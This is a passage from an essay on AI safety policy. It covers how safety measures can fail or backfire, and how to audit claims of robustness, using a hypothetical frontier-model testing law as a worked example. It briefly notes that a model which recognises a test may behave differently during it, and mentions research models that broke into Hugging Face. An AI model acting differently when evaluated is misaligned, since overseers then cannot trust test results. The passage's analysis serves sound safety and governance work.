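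People also disagree about how much the pause commitment was worth before Anthropic dropped it. Williams and Freund were less worried than others partly because they had never expected the company to pause. If they are right, *V* was already small and dropping the commitment lost little. Critics count the loss of trust as a separate harm, and the incentive to understate a model's abilities also suggests reversal.

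Export controls are harder to classify because the answer depends on their purpose. They might even increase the danger by keeping a rival behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, mathematically models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the gap is smaller, the lagging state cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

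*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment that also suggests this. Participants in an imaginary AI race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to choose unsafe development. This is weak evidence about governments, but it is a reason to ask what a rival will do after falling behind.

### How a useless measure becomes harmful

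A costly rule can give people a reason to hide the evidence that would trigger it. Suppose a company discovers an incident and expects that reporting it would delay a product at a cost of $100 million. New York's penalty for a first failure to report is at most $1 million, so the fine alone would not make reporting the cheaper choice, even if the company were certain to be caught. Lawsuits and lost trust would add to the cost of hiding the incident, but the total might still be less than $100 million.

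If a rule requires an expensive safeguard once a company finds evidence of danger, the company may withhold that evidence. The safeguard then stays off, and outsiders don't learn what the company found. Without the rule, the company might have published the evidence, and other people could have protected themselves. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for dropping its pause commitment.

Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide their capabilities.

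A power can also pass to someone who misuses it, and then the measure does harm because it works. For example, a faster, more reliable shutdown switch raises *V* under an honest overseer but makes *F* worse under a dishonest one.

The danger also grows with time. If each new government has an independent 10 per cent chance of appointing someone who would abuse the power, the chance that at least one of the next five does so is

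1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

Honest governments would use the power well in the meantime, so the benefits would add up too. But a single abuse could outweigh those benefits if it helped the abuser stay in office.

Finally, people may relax their other precautions because they trust the measure, like the family that threw out its fire extinguisher. Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments that rely on nonproliferation to do the same. Safety research might have a similar effect. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that company leaders and officials are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved safety problem. Solving the visible problems brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve those the leaders do not notice or understand. On this view, work on visible problems may have little value or even do harm, and making the hidden problems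 visible is more useful.

As a commenter pointed out, this argument works only if leaders stop for problems they can see. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. If leaders will release a system anyway, fixing its visible problems makes it safer without making the release happen sooner. Dai also mentions the researcher Paul Christiano's reply that some hidden problems may be impossible to solve without first solving visible ones.

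*Safety Not Guaranteed* has a similar result for states. When states avoid the riskiest versions of a technology, work to make those versions safer may reduce the danger less than expected, or even increase it. Suppose a state uses a cautious design with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and rejects a more powerful one with a 10 per cent chance. Researchers halve the risk of the powerful design, and the state decides that 5 per cent is acceptable and switches. Disaster is now five times as likely as before. If the researchers had cut the risk to 0.5 per cent, switching would have made everyone safer.

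Precautions can also spread from one company to another. Williams and Freund welcome a part of Anthropic's new policy that encourages this. If a competitor adopts a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, as long as the cost is similar.

### Do people take more risks when they feel safer?

Economists have studied this question for decades under the name of risk compensation, mostly in drivers. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that the first American car safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices, had not reduced driver deaths. As Peltzman and Strong explain in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, the rules seemed to have made accidents more frequent but less harmful, and the two effects cancelled out.

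The theory is that drivers want to be safe but also want to arrive quickly. An airbag makes fast driving less dangerous, so a driver can keep all the extra safety, give it all up for speed, or take some of each. The driver could even end up less safe than before.

Some later studies supported Peltzman. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers inferred that drivers had traded safety for speed. However, they did not observe anyone's speed, and because only 32 accidents in their original sample involved a possible or evident injury, they could easily have missed a real benefit.

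Most of the other evidence suggests that drivers give up only part of the benefit, if any. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths, though by much less than the US road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant support for risk compensation.

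Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that work and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Most estimates show no such increase, but a few do.

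Studies outside driving are even more reassuring. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, looked at reviews of research on cycling and skiing helmets, a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus, and two ways of preventing HIV infection. None found good evidence that protection led to riskier behaviour across a population. In six randomised trials, people asked to wear masks did not wash their hands less, and in two they reported washing more. Mantzari and colleagues add that observational studies report risk compensation more often than experiments do, which suggests some of the apparent effect comes from weaker research methods.

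Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "primitive" and says the remaining debate is about the size of the effect. For ordinary people, the effect is usually too small to cancel the benefit.

AI developers may have more in common with racing drivers, because they compete on speed. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. One sport in one decade is limited evidence, but it suggests that competition strengthens risk compensation.

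The seat belt studies also offer only limited reassurance because seat belts nearly always work, so the studies show little about what happens when people rely on a protection that then fails. Suppose a measure prevents 6 units of harm if its assumption holds and none if it fails, but people who trust it take risks that add 2 units of harm in either case. Then *V* falls from 6 to 4, and *F* falls from 0 to −2. With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the expected value drops from 2 to 0. Someone who studied only the years when the measure worked would still see a benefit of 4.

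### Can anyone know whether *F* is negative?

A sceptic might reply that a measure's effects continue for decades and that nobody can foresee enough of them to know whether *F* is positive or negative. For example, export controls might delay a dangerous model by a year but also deepen a rivalry that lasts fifty years.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this kind of doubt in *Cluelessness*. She first considers effects we can only guess at. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator. Not helping her might do the same, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. The real effects of the two choices will differ enormously, but these possibilities cancel out in a calculation of expected value, so they give us no reason to prefer either choice.

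The problem is harder when there are specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Distributing bednets against malaria is one example. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, which could be good or bad for everyone else, and outside funding for health care might lead governments to provide less themselves. Export controls present much the same difficulty.

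One response that Greaves explores is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. In the example at the start of this section, that could mean letting *F* range from −5 to 5. The sign of *F* is then unknown, but the measure's expected value lies between 1.5 and 6.5, so it is still worth having. Its value becomes unclear only if the range extends below −8. A planner therefore needs to know roughly how bad a failure could be, which is often easier to judge than whether its distant effects are good or bad overall.

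If the range does extend that far, the choice depends on one's view of how to act when one's own estimates conflict. The most permissive rule that Greaves considers allows both adopting the measure and rejecting it, while the strictest allows neither. Greaves finds a third rule, which leaves the matter indeterminate, more promising as an explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

A thorough sceptic would also doubt *V*, and then no range would be narrow enough. But the same doubt applies to doing nothing and, as Greaves notes, to raising taxes or choosing a job, which most people manage without paralysis. Greaves is unsure how deep the problem goes. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that it is worse than Greaves believes, because the distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

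Even without such a general doubt, one overlooked argument can reverse a plan. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls this a crucial consideration, and compares it to a hiker's discovery that the magnet in the compass has come loose. Several such arguments can follow one another and point in opposite directions. Bostrom's example is whether to fund nanotechnology:

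- It could improve medicine and clean energy, so fund it.
- It could also produce terrible weapons, so don't.
- Irresponsible people will develop it if responsible people refrain, so fund it after all.
- The responsible people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare, so don't.
- Serious preparation starts only when a large project does, so begin one at once.

Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think the last one settles the matter. Arguments about AI policy often follow a similar pattern. Bostrom advises avoiding hasty, irreversible actions, looking for missing arguments, and changing an estimate by less than a striking new argument seems to require. He also recommends improving society's ability to think through such questions, but admits that a further argument could overturn even that recommendation.

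A measure is worth more in the formula if it can be undone. If people notice a reversal and withdraw the measure after a quarter of the harm has occurred, *F* rises from −12 to −3 and the expected value from −2 to 2.5. A government can repeal an export rule, although repeal will not remove a chip industry that a rival has built in the meantime. An election that a shutdown order has decided is much harder to undo.

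## How to audit a claim of robustness

A planner who finds a weak assumption before a measure takes effect can still change the measure easily. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, the source of the terms "load-bearing" and "vulnerable", describes how to find such assumptions. Dewar and Morlie Levin, a colleague at RAND, began work on the method in 1987 to help the US Army plan for the next 30 years. After the Berlin Wall fell two years later, the Army had to worry about many more of its assumptions.

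The method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find the ones that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.
3. Set signposts, which are observable events or thresholds showing that an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption less likely to fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a government wants to audit a proposed law on testing frontier models. Developers would have to give each new model to a government institute 30 days before release, and officials could block the release if the institute found a serious danger. The law's supporters call it robust, by which they mean that it will keep dangerous models off the market however AI develops.

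### Listing the assumptions

Few plans list their assumptions. In an earlier report, Dewar and three RAND colleagues advise looking for the choices in a plan and asking what would have to be true for each one to be right. An army's decision to favour attack over defence reveals much more about its assumptions than a promise to train excellent soldiers, because no army would choose to train bad ones.

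The testing law contains several such choices. Allowing 30 days for testing makes sense only if testers can reach a conclusion in that time. The power to block a release is useful only if officials will use it. Requiring tests before release implies that the danger begins then, but one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The government could extend the law to models that companies use internally, or the law's supporters could limit their claim to released models. This section assumes they limit the claim.

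This step works only on plans that involve hard choices. The RAND team tried it on an Army equipment wish list that ignored cost, and learned little because the list had something for almost any future. Many recommendations on AI policy have the same problem. Nobody can audit a call for "more government expertise" until somebody specifies how many experts the government should hire, for which agency, and what it should give up to pay for them.

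The team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, 15 stated and eight hidden. Among the examples the team published, only the hidden ones were arguably load-bearing. One hidden assumption was that American long-range weapons would work against future enemies. The doctrine relied on those weapons but did not discuss what to do if they failed.

For the testing law, five of the six common assumptions seem worth checking: clear signals, working institutions, gradual growth, few actors, and a response fast enough for testers and officials to deal with an unfamiliar danger within the 30 days.

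The law also depends on trustworthy overseers, since a corrupt official could block a model to help a competitor. The auditor should consider this failure separately from those that only make the law useless, because it would make the law harmful.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

To find which assumptions a claim depends on, the auditor supposes that each one in turn is false. The institute has nothing to report if the tests cannot reveal danger, and its reports achieve nothing if officials ignore it. The law therefore needs both clear signals and working institutions.

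The law fails only if models improve quickly and the response is slow. If models improve gradually, the results for one model give warning about the next, so officials who need months to agree on a response can start early. If a model is suddenly much more capable, a fast institute can still catch it within the 30 days.

The number of companies makes no difference as long as the law covers all of them and the institute can hire enough testers.

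Almost any assumption will fail eventually, so the auditor has to set a time limit before judging which are vulnerable. Three years would be reasonable for this law. Dewar and colleagues stress that the auditor should ask what could happen in that time, which is broader than asking what will happen. They mention the Swiss watchmakers who produced the first digital watch, dismissed it as a curiosity, and then lost much of the market to Japanese companies.

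At this stage, outsiders may be more useful than people who know the plan well. For the Army study, the team asked 16 experts at RAND to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before working out what the Army should now be doing. Their questions showed which changes they thought mattered most, and no one had to make a forecast. An auditor could ask a biologist and a former minister to do the same for the testing law.

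All four assumptions that affect the law could fail within three years. Anthropic has already found its biology tests ambiguous, and METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI let its hacking tests continue after an alarm in June, and a government institute could be just as slow or reluctant to act.

*A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (Leveson, 2015) adapts Dewar's method for engineers. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, wants them to ask whether an assumption could fail during a system's lifetime rather than how probable that is, because engineers often calculate tiny probabilities that turn out to be wrong. For example, Boeing assumed that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 aircraft would have one failure of a certain kind in 10 million flight hours. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours,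 nearly 400 times the expected rate.

The advice helps in deciding which dangers to keep watching, because an early guess of "one in a million" can remove a danger from discussion for years. It helps less in deciding where to spend money, because so many dangers are possible. Leveson accepts that engineers can ignore some remote events, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, and would rank the rest mainly by how much harm they could do.

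### Signposts with an action attached

According to Dewar and colleagues, a good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. They found the first condition especially difficult to meet. For an Army scenario in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, they could not name a single event that would show this had happened. Even seven peacekeeping missions would only be a hint. Biology tests have much the same problem, since several worrying results may still not amount to a clear finding.

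RAND's examples of faked signals include false messages from an enemy. The testing law has an unusual version of this problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

Leveson's "leading indicators" are much like Dewar's signposts, but Leveson's requirements are stricter. Each indicator must have an assumption that it tracks, a method and a time for checking it, and an action to take if the assumption has failed. Someone must also be responsible for the check and the follow-up.

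Two disasters show why this strictness is needed. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA was collecting 600 safety measures a month, and none of them helped to predict the loss. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, by contrast, an audit found most of the relevant faults two years before the 1984 gas leak, but the owner, Union Carbide, did not make sure that anyone fixed them. The plant had also turned off the refrigeration for its most dangerous chemical and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. An AI developer that raises a capability threshold as its models approach it could lose its warning in the same way.

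One of Leveson's examples applies almost directly to the testing law. After the Columbia disaster, NASA gave an independent group the power to approve technical decisions that affected safety. If approvals took too long, engineers might work around the group, so Leveson suggests tracking how long its reviews take. AI companies would have a similar reason to bypass a slow testing institute.

The table applies the same approach to the testing law. The numbers are illustrative.

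| Assumption | Signpost | Who checks, and when | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signals | Testers miss a dangerous ability that an auditor has deliberately hidden in a practice model | Outside auditor, twice a year | Treat unclear results as failures until the tests improve |
| Working institutions | Officials take more than seven days to decide after a worrying report | The legislature's auditor, after every such report | Keep the release blocked until they decide |
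| Gradual growth | A model scores above the range that testers forecast before they saw it | The institute's chief scientist, for every model | Extend the test from 30 days to 60 |
| Fast response | The average test takes more than 20 days | The legislature's auditor, every three months | Hire more testers |

An auditor can give testers a model with a hidden ability that the auditor already knows about, and see whether they find it. Disagreement among experts is a more obvious sign that a result is unclear, but if a test misses a danger completely, the experts may all agree that the model is safe.

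### Acting before the assumption fails

Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with an unreliable car. Taking it to a garage before a trip is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Joining a club that rescues stranded drivers is a hedging action, because it helps only after the car has broken down.

For the testing law, shaping actions include training testers early and agreeing before each test which results would block a release. To find hedging actions, the auditor should imagine a particular failure in detail. For example, the institute approves a model in February, and in April the police discover that a criminal group has used it to grow a dangerous virus. Officials would then wish they had the power to make the company withdraw the model, and that suppliers of biological materials had been checking their customers. The government can arrange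 both now. Dewar and colleagues strongly recommend detailed scenarios of this kind because, in their experience, people think of more responses when the failure is vivid.

No government can take every useful precaution at once, so the auditor also has to consider timing. The latest safe date to start preparing is

earliest plausible failure − time needed to prepare

In RAND's example, if an assumption will hold for at least 25 years and preparing for its failure takes eight, no action is needed for another 17 years. If it could fail in 20 years and preparation takes 20, action is needed today. If AI could make a sudden jump next year and it takes 18 months to train enough testers, the government is already six months late.

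Waiting for a signpost is safe only if it will appear early enough to leave time to respond. Some biological studies are too slow for this. The trial with 153 novices took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. An institute with 30 days could not finish such a study if it started when the model arrived. It would have to test earlier models and estimate how much the new one adds.

Preparing for a failure can also make the failure more likely. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce, but backing away to get a head start may provoke the attack. If the government announced that companies could release models untested whenever the institute was overloaded, companies would have a reason to overload it.

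### Does the method prevent surprises?

The RAND report calls the method "not a panacea" and says that the result is only as good as the people who apply it. Dewar's later book adds that no planner can foresee every way a plan might fail, and that the method contributes little when the world is stable. The method is also mainly for plans that already exist, a role that Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, calls "a relatively narrow niche".

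The evidence that the method works is weak, partly because surprises that never happen are hard to count. Dewar reports that a typical audit finds one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. In late 2000, for instance, an audit found that a manufacturing company's plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar concludes that the company was neither entirely surprised nor entirely prepared.

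A more impressive story in the RAND report is about the oil company Shell, whose planners imagined the Soviet Union opening up to the West and selling more gas to Europe, which would push prices down. They identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of several possible leaders of such a change. Because a fall in prices was plausible, Shell worked to reduce the cost of a planned gas platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. After oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

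But Shell used its own scenario method, and people tend to retell the scenarios that came true. The RAND report also had to presume that Shell followed the plan it had made for that scenario, because the account it relied on gave no details.

Leveson admits that personal experience with the approach is not scientific proof. Other researchers tried a related method at a drinking-water plant, where it produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff. Managers thought 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. This is good evidence that a structured search can find useful warning signs that experienced people have missed, but it does not show that the plant had fewer accidents afterwards.

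Dewar and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. Researchers could follow a plan for many years and still not know how it would have fared without the audit, unless they had a competing plan to compare it with. A modest comparison may be possible in AI, because about a dozen developers have published similar safety frameworks. Auditors could examine a random half of these frameworks and, after three years, check how often each of the dozen companies had faced events it had no plan for. Twelve companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison would be better evidence than a collection of success stories.

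### Thirty-two scenarios

Assumptions can also fail together. With *M* assumptions, there are 2^*M* − 1 combinations in which at least one fails, so the five behind the testing law give 31. Dewar and colleagues recommend examining one failure at a time, because a workshop that spends days on each scenario could not cover every combination.

Checking assumptions one at a time would miss an important weakness in the testing law. The law holds under fast growth alone and under slow response alone, but fails when the two are combined. Dewar and colleagues allow exceptions for combinations that clearly deserve attention, but someone has to suspect the combination first.

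A computer can check the combinations instead. *Thinking inside the box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) describes one way to do this, called scenario discovery. An analyst models the policy in many scenarios and marks those in which it fails. An algorithm then looks for simple conditions that many of the failures share. According to *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009), the purpose is to let decision-makers hedge against those conditions. *Scenario discovery*, an online guide from Uncertain Futures, lists uses in climate policy and water management.

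The testing law is simple enough to analyse by hand. Each assumption either holds or fails, which gives 2⁵ = 32 scenarios, including the one in which all five hold. The law succeeds if

signals are clear **and** institutions act **and** (growth is gradual **or** response is fast)

There is one way to meet each of the first two conditions and three ways to meet the third. The "few actors" assumption can either hold or fail, so the law succeeds in 1 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 scenarios and fails in the other 26.

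In 16 of those failures, the signals are unclear. In another eight, the signals are clear but institutions don't act on them. In the last two, the signals are clear and institutions act, but growth is fast and the response is slow.

Analysts judge a condition partly by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all failures that meet the condition. Density is the share of scenarios meeting the condition that are failures. Signals are unclear in 16 scenarios, all of them failures, so the density is 16/16, or 100 per cent. There are 26 failures in total, so the coverage is 16/26, or about 62 per cent.

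| Condition | Scenarios | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals are unclear | 16 | 16 | 100% | 62% |
| Institutions are idle | 16 | 16 | 100% | 62% |
| Growth is fast and response is slow | 8 | 8 | 100% | 31% |
| Growth is fast | 16 | 14 | 88% | 54% |
| There are many actors | 16 | 13 | 81% | 50% |

Some failures meet more than one condition, so the coverage figures add up to more than 100 per cent. A warning that mentions only unclear signals is easy to remember but misses 10 of the 26 failures. Adding idle institutions raises the coverage to 24, and adding fast growth with slow response covers the other two. Analysts have to balance coverage and density against interpretability, since a warning with 15 conditions is too complicated to use.

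The last row shows that the number of actors makes no difference in this model. The law fails in 81 per cent of the scenarios with many actors, the same share as in all 32 scenarios (26/32). But this result depends on the standard of success, which counts only models from companies that the law covers. If the government wanted to stop every dangerous model from reaching the public, a foreign developer could defeat the law by releasing its model's weights. The law's success would then depend on the assumption that there are few actors, and it would succeed in only three of the 32 scenarios.

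Real studies are harder because their variables can take too many values for a computer to run every case. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) warns that PRIM, a common search algorithm, tends to overfit, which means it can find patterns that exist only in the cases the analyst happened to run.

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) evaluated scenario discovery with behavioural experiments and interviews. Such experiments can show whether people understand and use the scenarios, but not whether a plan will survive a crisis.

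### Counts are not probabilities

It would be a mistake to conclude that the testing law has a 6 in 32 chance of success, because the scenarios are not equally likely. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that signals will be clear, a 90 per cent chance that institutions will act, an 80 per cent chance that growth will be gradual and a 50 per cent chance that the response will be fast. If these are independent, the law's chance of success is

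0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 73 per cent

A pessimist who puts the same four chances at 40, 50, 30 and 20 per cent gets

0.4 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 9 per cent

They agree on which scenarios succeed and disagree only about how likely those scenarios are.

The counts are also a poor guide to what the government should fix first. Unclear signals account for 16 failures and idle institutions for only eight more because the count began with signals. If the count had begun with institutions, they would account for 16 failures and unclear signals for only eight more.

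On the pessimist's figures, making the response reliably fast would raise the law's chance of success from 9 per cent to 20 per cent, while making the institutions perfectly reliable would raise it only to about 18 per cent. The pessimist should therefore worry about slow testing at least as much as about idle officials, even though fast growth with slow response accounts for only the last two failures.

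Both calculations treat the assumptions as independent, which probably makes the law look more robust than it is. A sudden jump in ability could make test results harder to interpret and also leave less time to respond.

### Which plan is more robust?

Suppose the government can afford one of two plans. Plan A spends the whole budget on testing models. Plan B spends part of it on testing and the rest on defences that work even when a test misses the danger, such as checks on people who buy dangerous biological materials. The table gives invented scores for how much each plan would achieve. The tests give clear results in the first three scenarios but not in the fourth.

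| Plan | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Average | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 | 5 | 4 |

Plan A scores best in the first three scenarios, so it has no regret there. In the fourth, plan B scores 5 more, so plan A has a regret of 5. Plan B has a regret of 4 in each of the first three scenarios and none in the fourth.

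Plan A has the better average, while plan B has the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret. Supporters of either plan could therefore call it more robust.

Each measure also contains a judgement that its users may not notice. The average treats the four scenarios as equally likely. If *p* is the chance of the fourth scenario, plan B has the higher expected score when

6(1 − *p*) + 5*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 4/9

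so someone who thinks that the tests are more likely than not to be unclear should prefer plan B even on average.

Comparing plans by their worst case means looking only at each plan's lowest score. If plan B scored 1 in every scenario, it would rank above plan A, whose lowest score is 0, although almost nobody would choose plan B.

A plan's greatest regret depends on which other plans it is compared with. Suppose somebody proposes a plan C that scores 12 in the first scenario and zero in the others. Plan B's greatest regret rises from 4 to 6 while plan A's stays at 5, so A now ranks above B, even though nobody would choose plan C.

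An auditor could instead count the scenarios in which a plan meets a minimum score. With a minimum of 5, plan B passes in all four scenarios and plan A in three. With a minimum of 8, plan A still passes in three and plan B in none. Because the minimum determines which plan ranks higher, the government should set it before seeing the scores.

McPhail and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement in their case studies, which included extra water supplies for Adelaide, Australia, and the operation of an Italian lake. No single measure suits every decision, but an audit can report several and explain why they disagree. In the example, the fourth scenario causes the disagreement, so the government could learn more by investigating how likely unclear results are than by arguing about the meaning of "robust".

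### Searching near a best guess

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis, which measures a plan's robustness by how wrong a best guess can be before the plan stops meeting its standard. If *g* is the best guess of an uncertain quantity, the plan's robustness is the largest error *h* for which the plan still meets its standard at every value between *g* − *h* and *g* + *h*. The method is attractive because the planner doesn't need probabilities.

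Critics, most prominently the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, object that the analysis searches only near the best guess. People turn to such methods because they are deeply uncertain, so their best guess may be badly wrong. The search for each plan also stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the result.

Suppose the testing institute has to update its tests as training methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess was that the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Suppose yearly updates are good enough if the yearly fall is at most 14-fold, and monthly updates are worth their cost only if it is at least 7-fold.

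Yearly updates work if the true figure is at most 14, and monthly updates work if it is at least 7. Info-gap analysis rates yearly updates as more robust because they can tolerate an error of 4 from the best guess of 10, while monthly updates can tolerate only 3. But if the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 50, monthly updates work across much more of that range (7 to 50) than yearly updates do (2 to 14).

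Info-gap analysis sets no limit on the size of the error it considers, as its defenders point out, but this does not answer the objection. The search for yearly updates still ends at 14, and the much wider range in which monthly updates would work never counts in their favour. The analysis is reasonable when the best guess comes from plenty of relevant experience. AI forecasts seldom do, so an auditor should also check how each plan performs far from the best guess.

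### A checklist, and how audits go wrong

An auditor could put these questions to anyone who calls a safety measure robust:

1. What exactly is the measure, which scenarios does the claim cover, and what would count as success?
2. What would have to be true for each choice in the plan to be right?
3. Which of these assumptions would defeat the measure if they failed, alone or together?
4. Which of them could fail within the period that the plan covers?
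5. Would the measure then be useless or harmful?
6. What would show that an assumption was failing, who would check, and what would they have to do?
7. Which preparations must start now because a warning would come too late?
8. Would a different measure of robustness change the choice?

An audit can easily produce a very long list of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues set no firm limit but say 2,000 is clearly too many. They advise keeping a long list at first, because deleting an assumption early may remove the one that matters. If the list has to shrink, the organisation's leaders should help decide what to drop, since they will bear the risk. Experience in business suggests developing only three to six detailed scenarios, because more become unwieldy and fewer point to a lack of imagination.

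Bias from reviewers who are sympathetic to a plan is harder to notice. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance on a similar method that the results may depend on who takes part and how the organiser runs the session. The RAND team had this problem too, because all 16 of its experts worked at RAND, although almost half were serving officers on secondment. An audit of the testing law should include a company that opposes the law and someone who expects AI to improve in sudden jumps. Dewar also suggests showing outsiders a list and telling them it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which encourages them to point out an obvious omission.

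The most damaging mistake is to set signposts that nobody has to act on. In 2006 a trainee at TEPCO worked out what a high tsunami would do to a reactor at Fukushima, but no rule required managers to respond. Leveson recommends writing the response before the warning appears, because people under pressure easily find reasons to doubt bad news. An independent organisation may also need to do the monitoring, since a project's managers have deadlines and budgets to protect.

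The testing law could make inaction safe by keeping a model off the market until officials approve it. That would reduce the law's dependence on officials who act promptly, but it would also delay harmless models whenever the institute fell behind. Companies would then reasonably complain and press the legislature to remove the rule. The institute therefore needs reserve money that it can spend on extra testers as soon as its average test takes more than 20 days.
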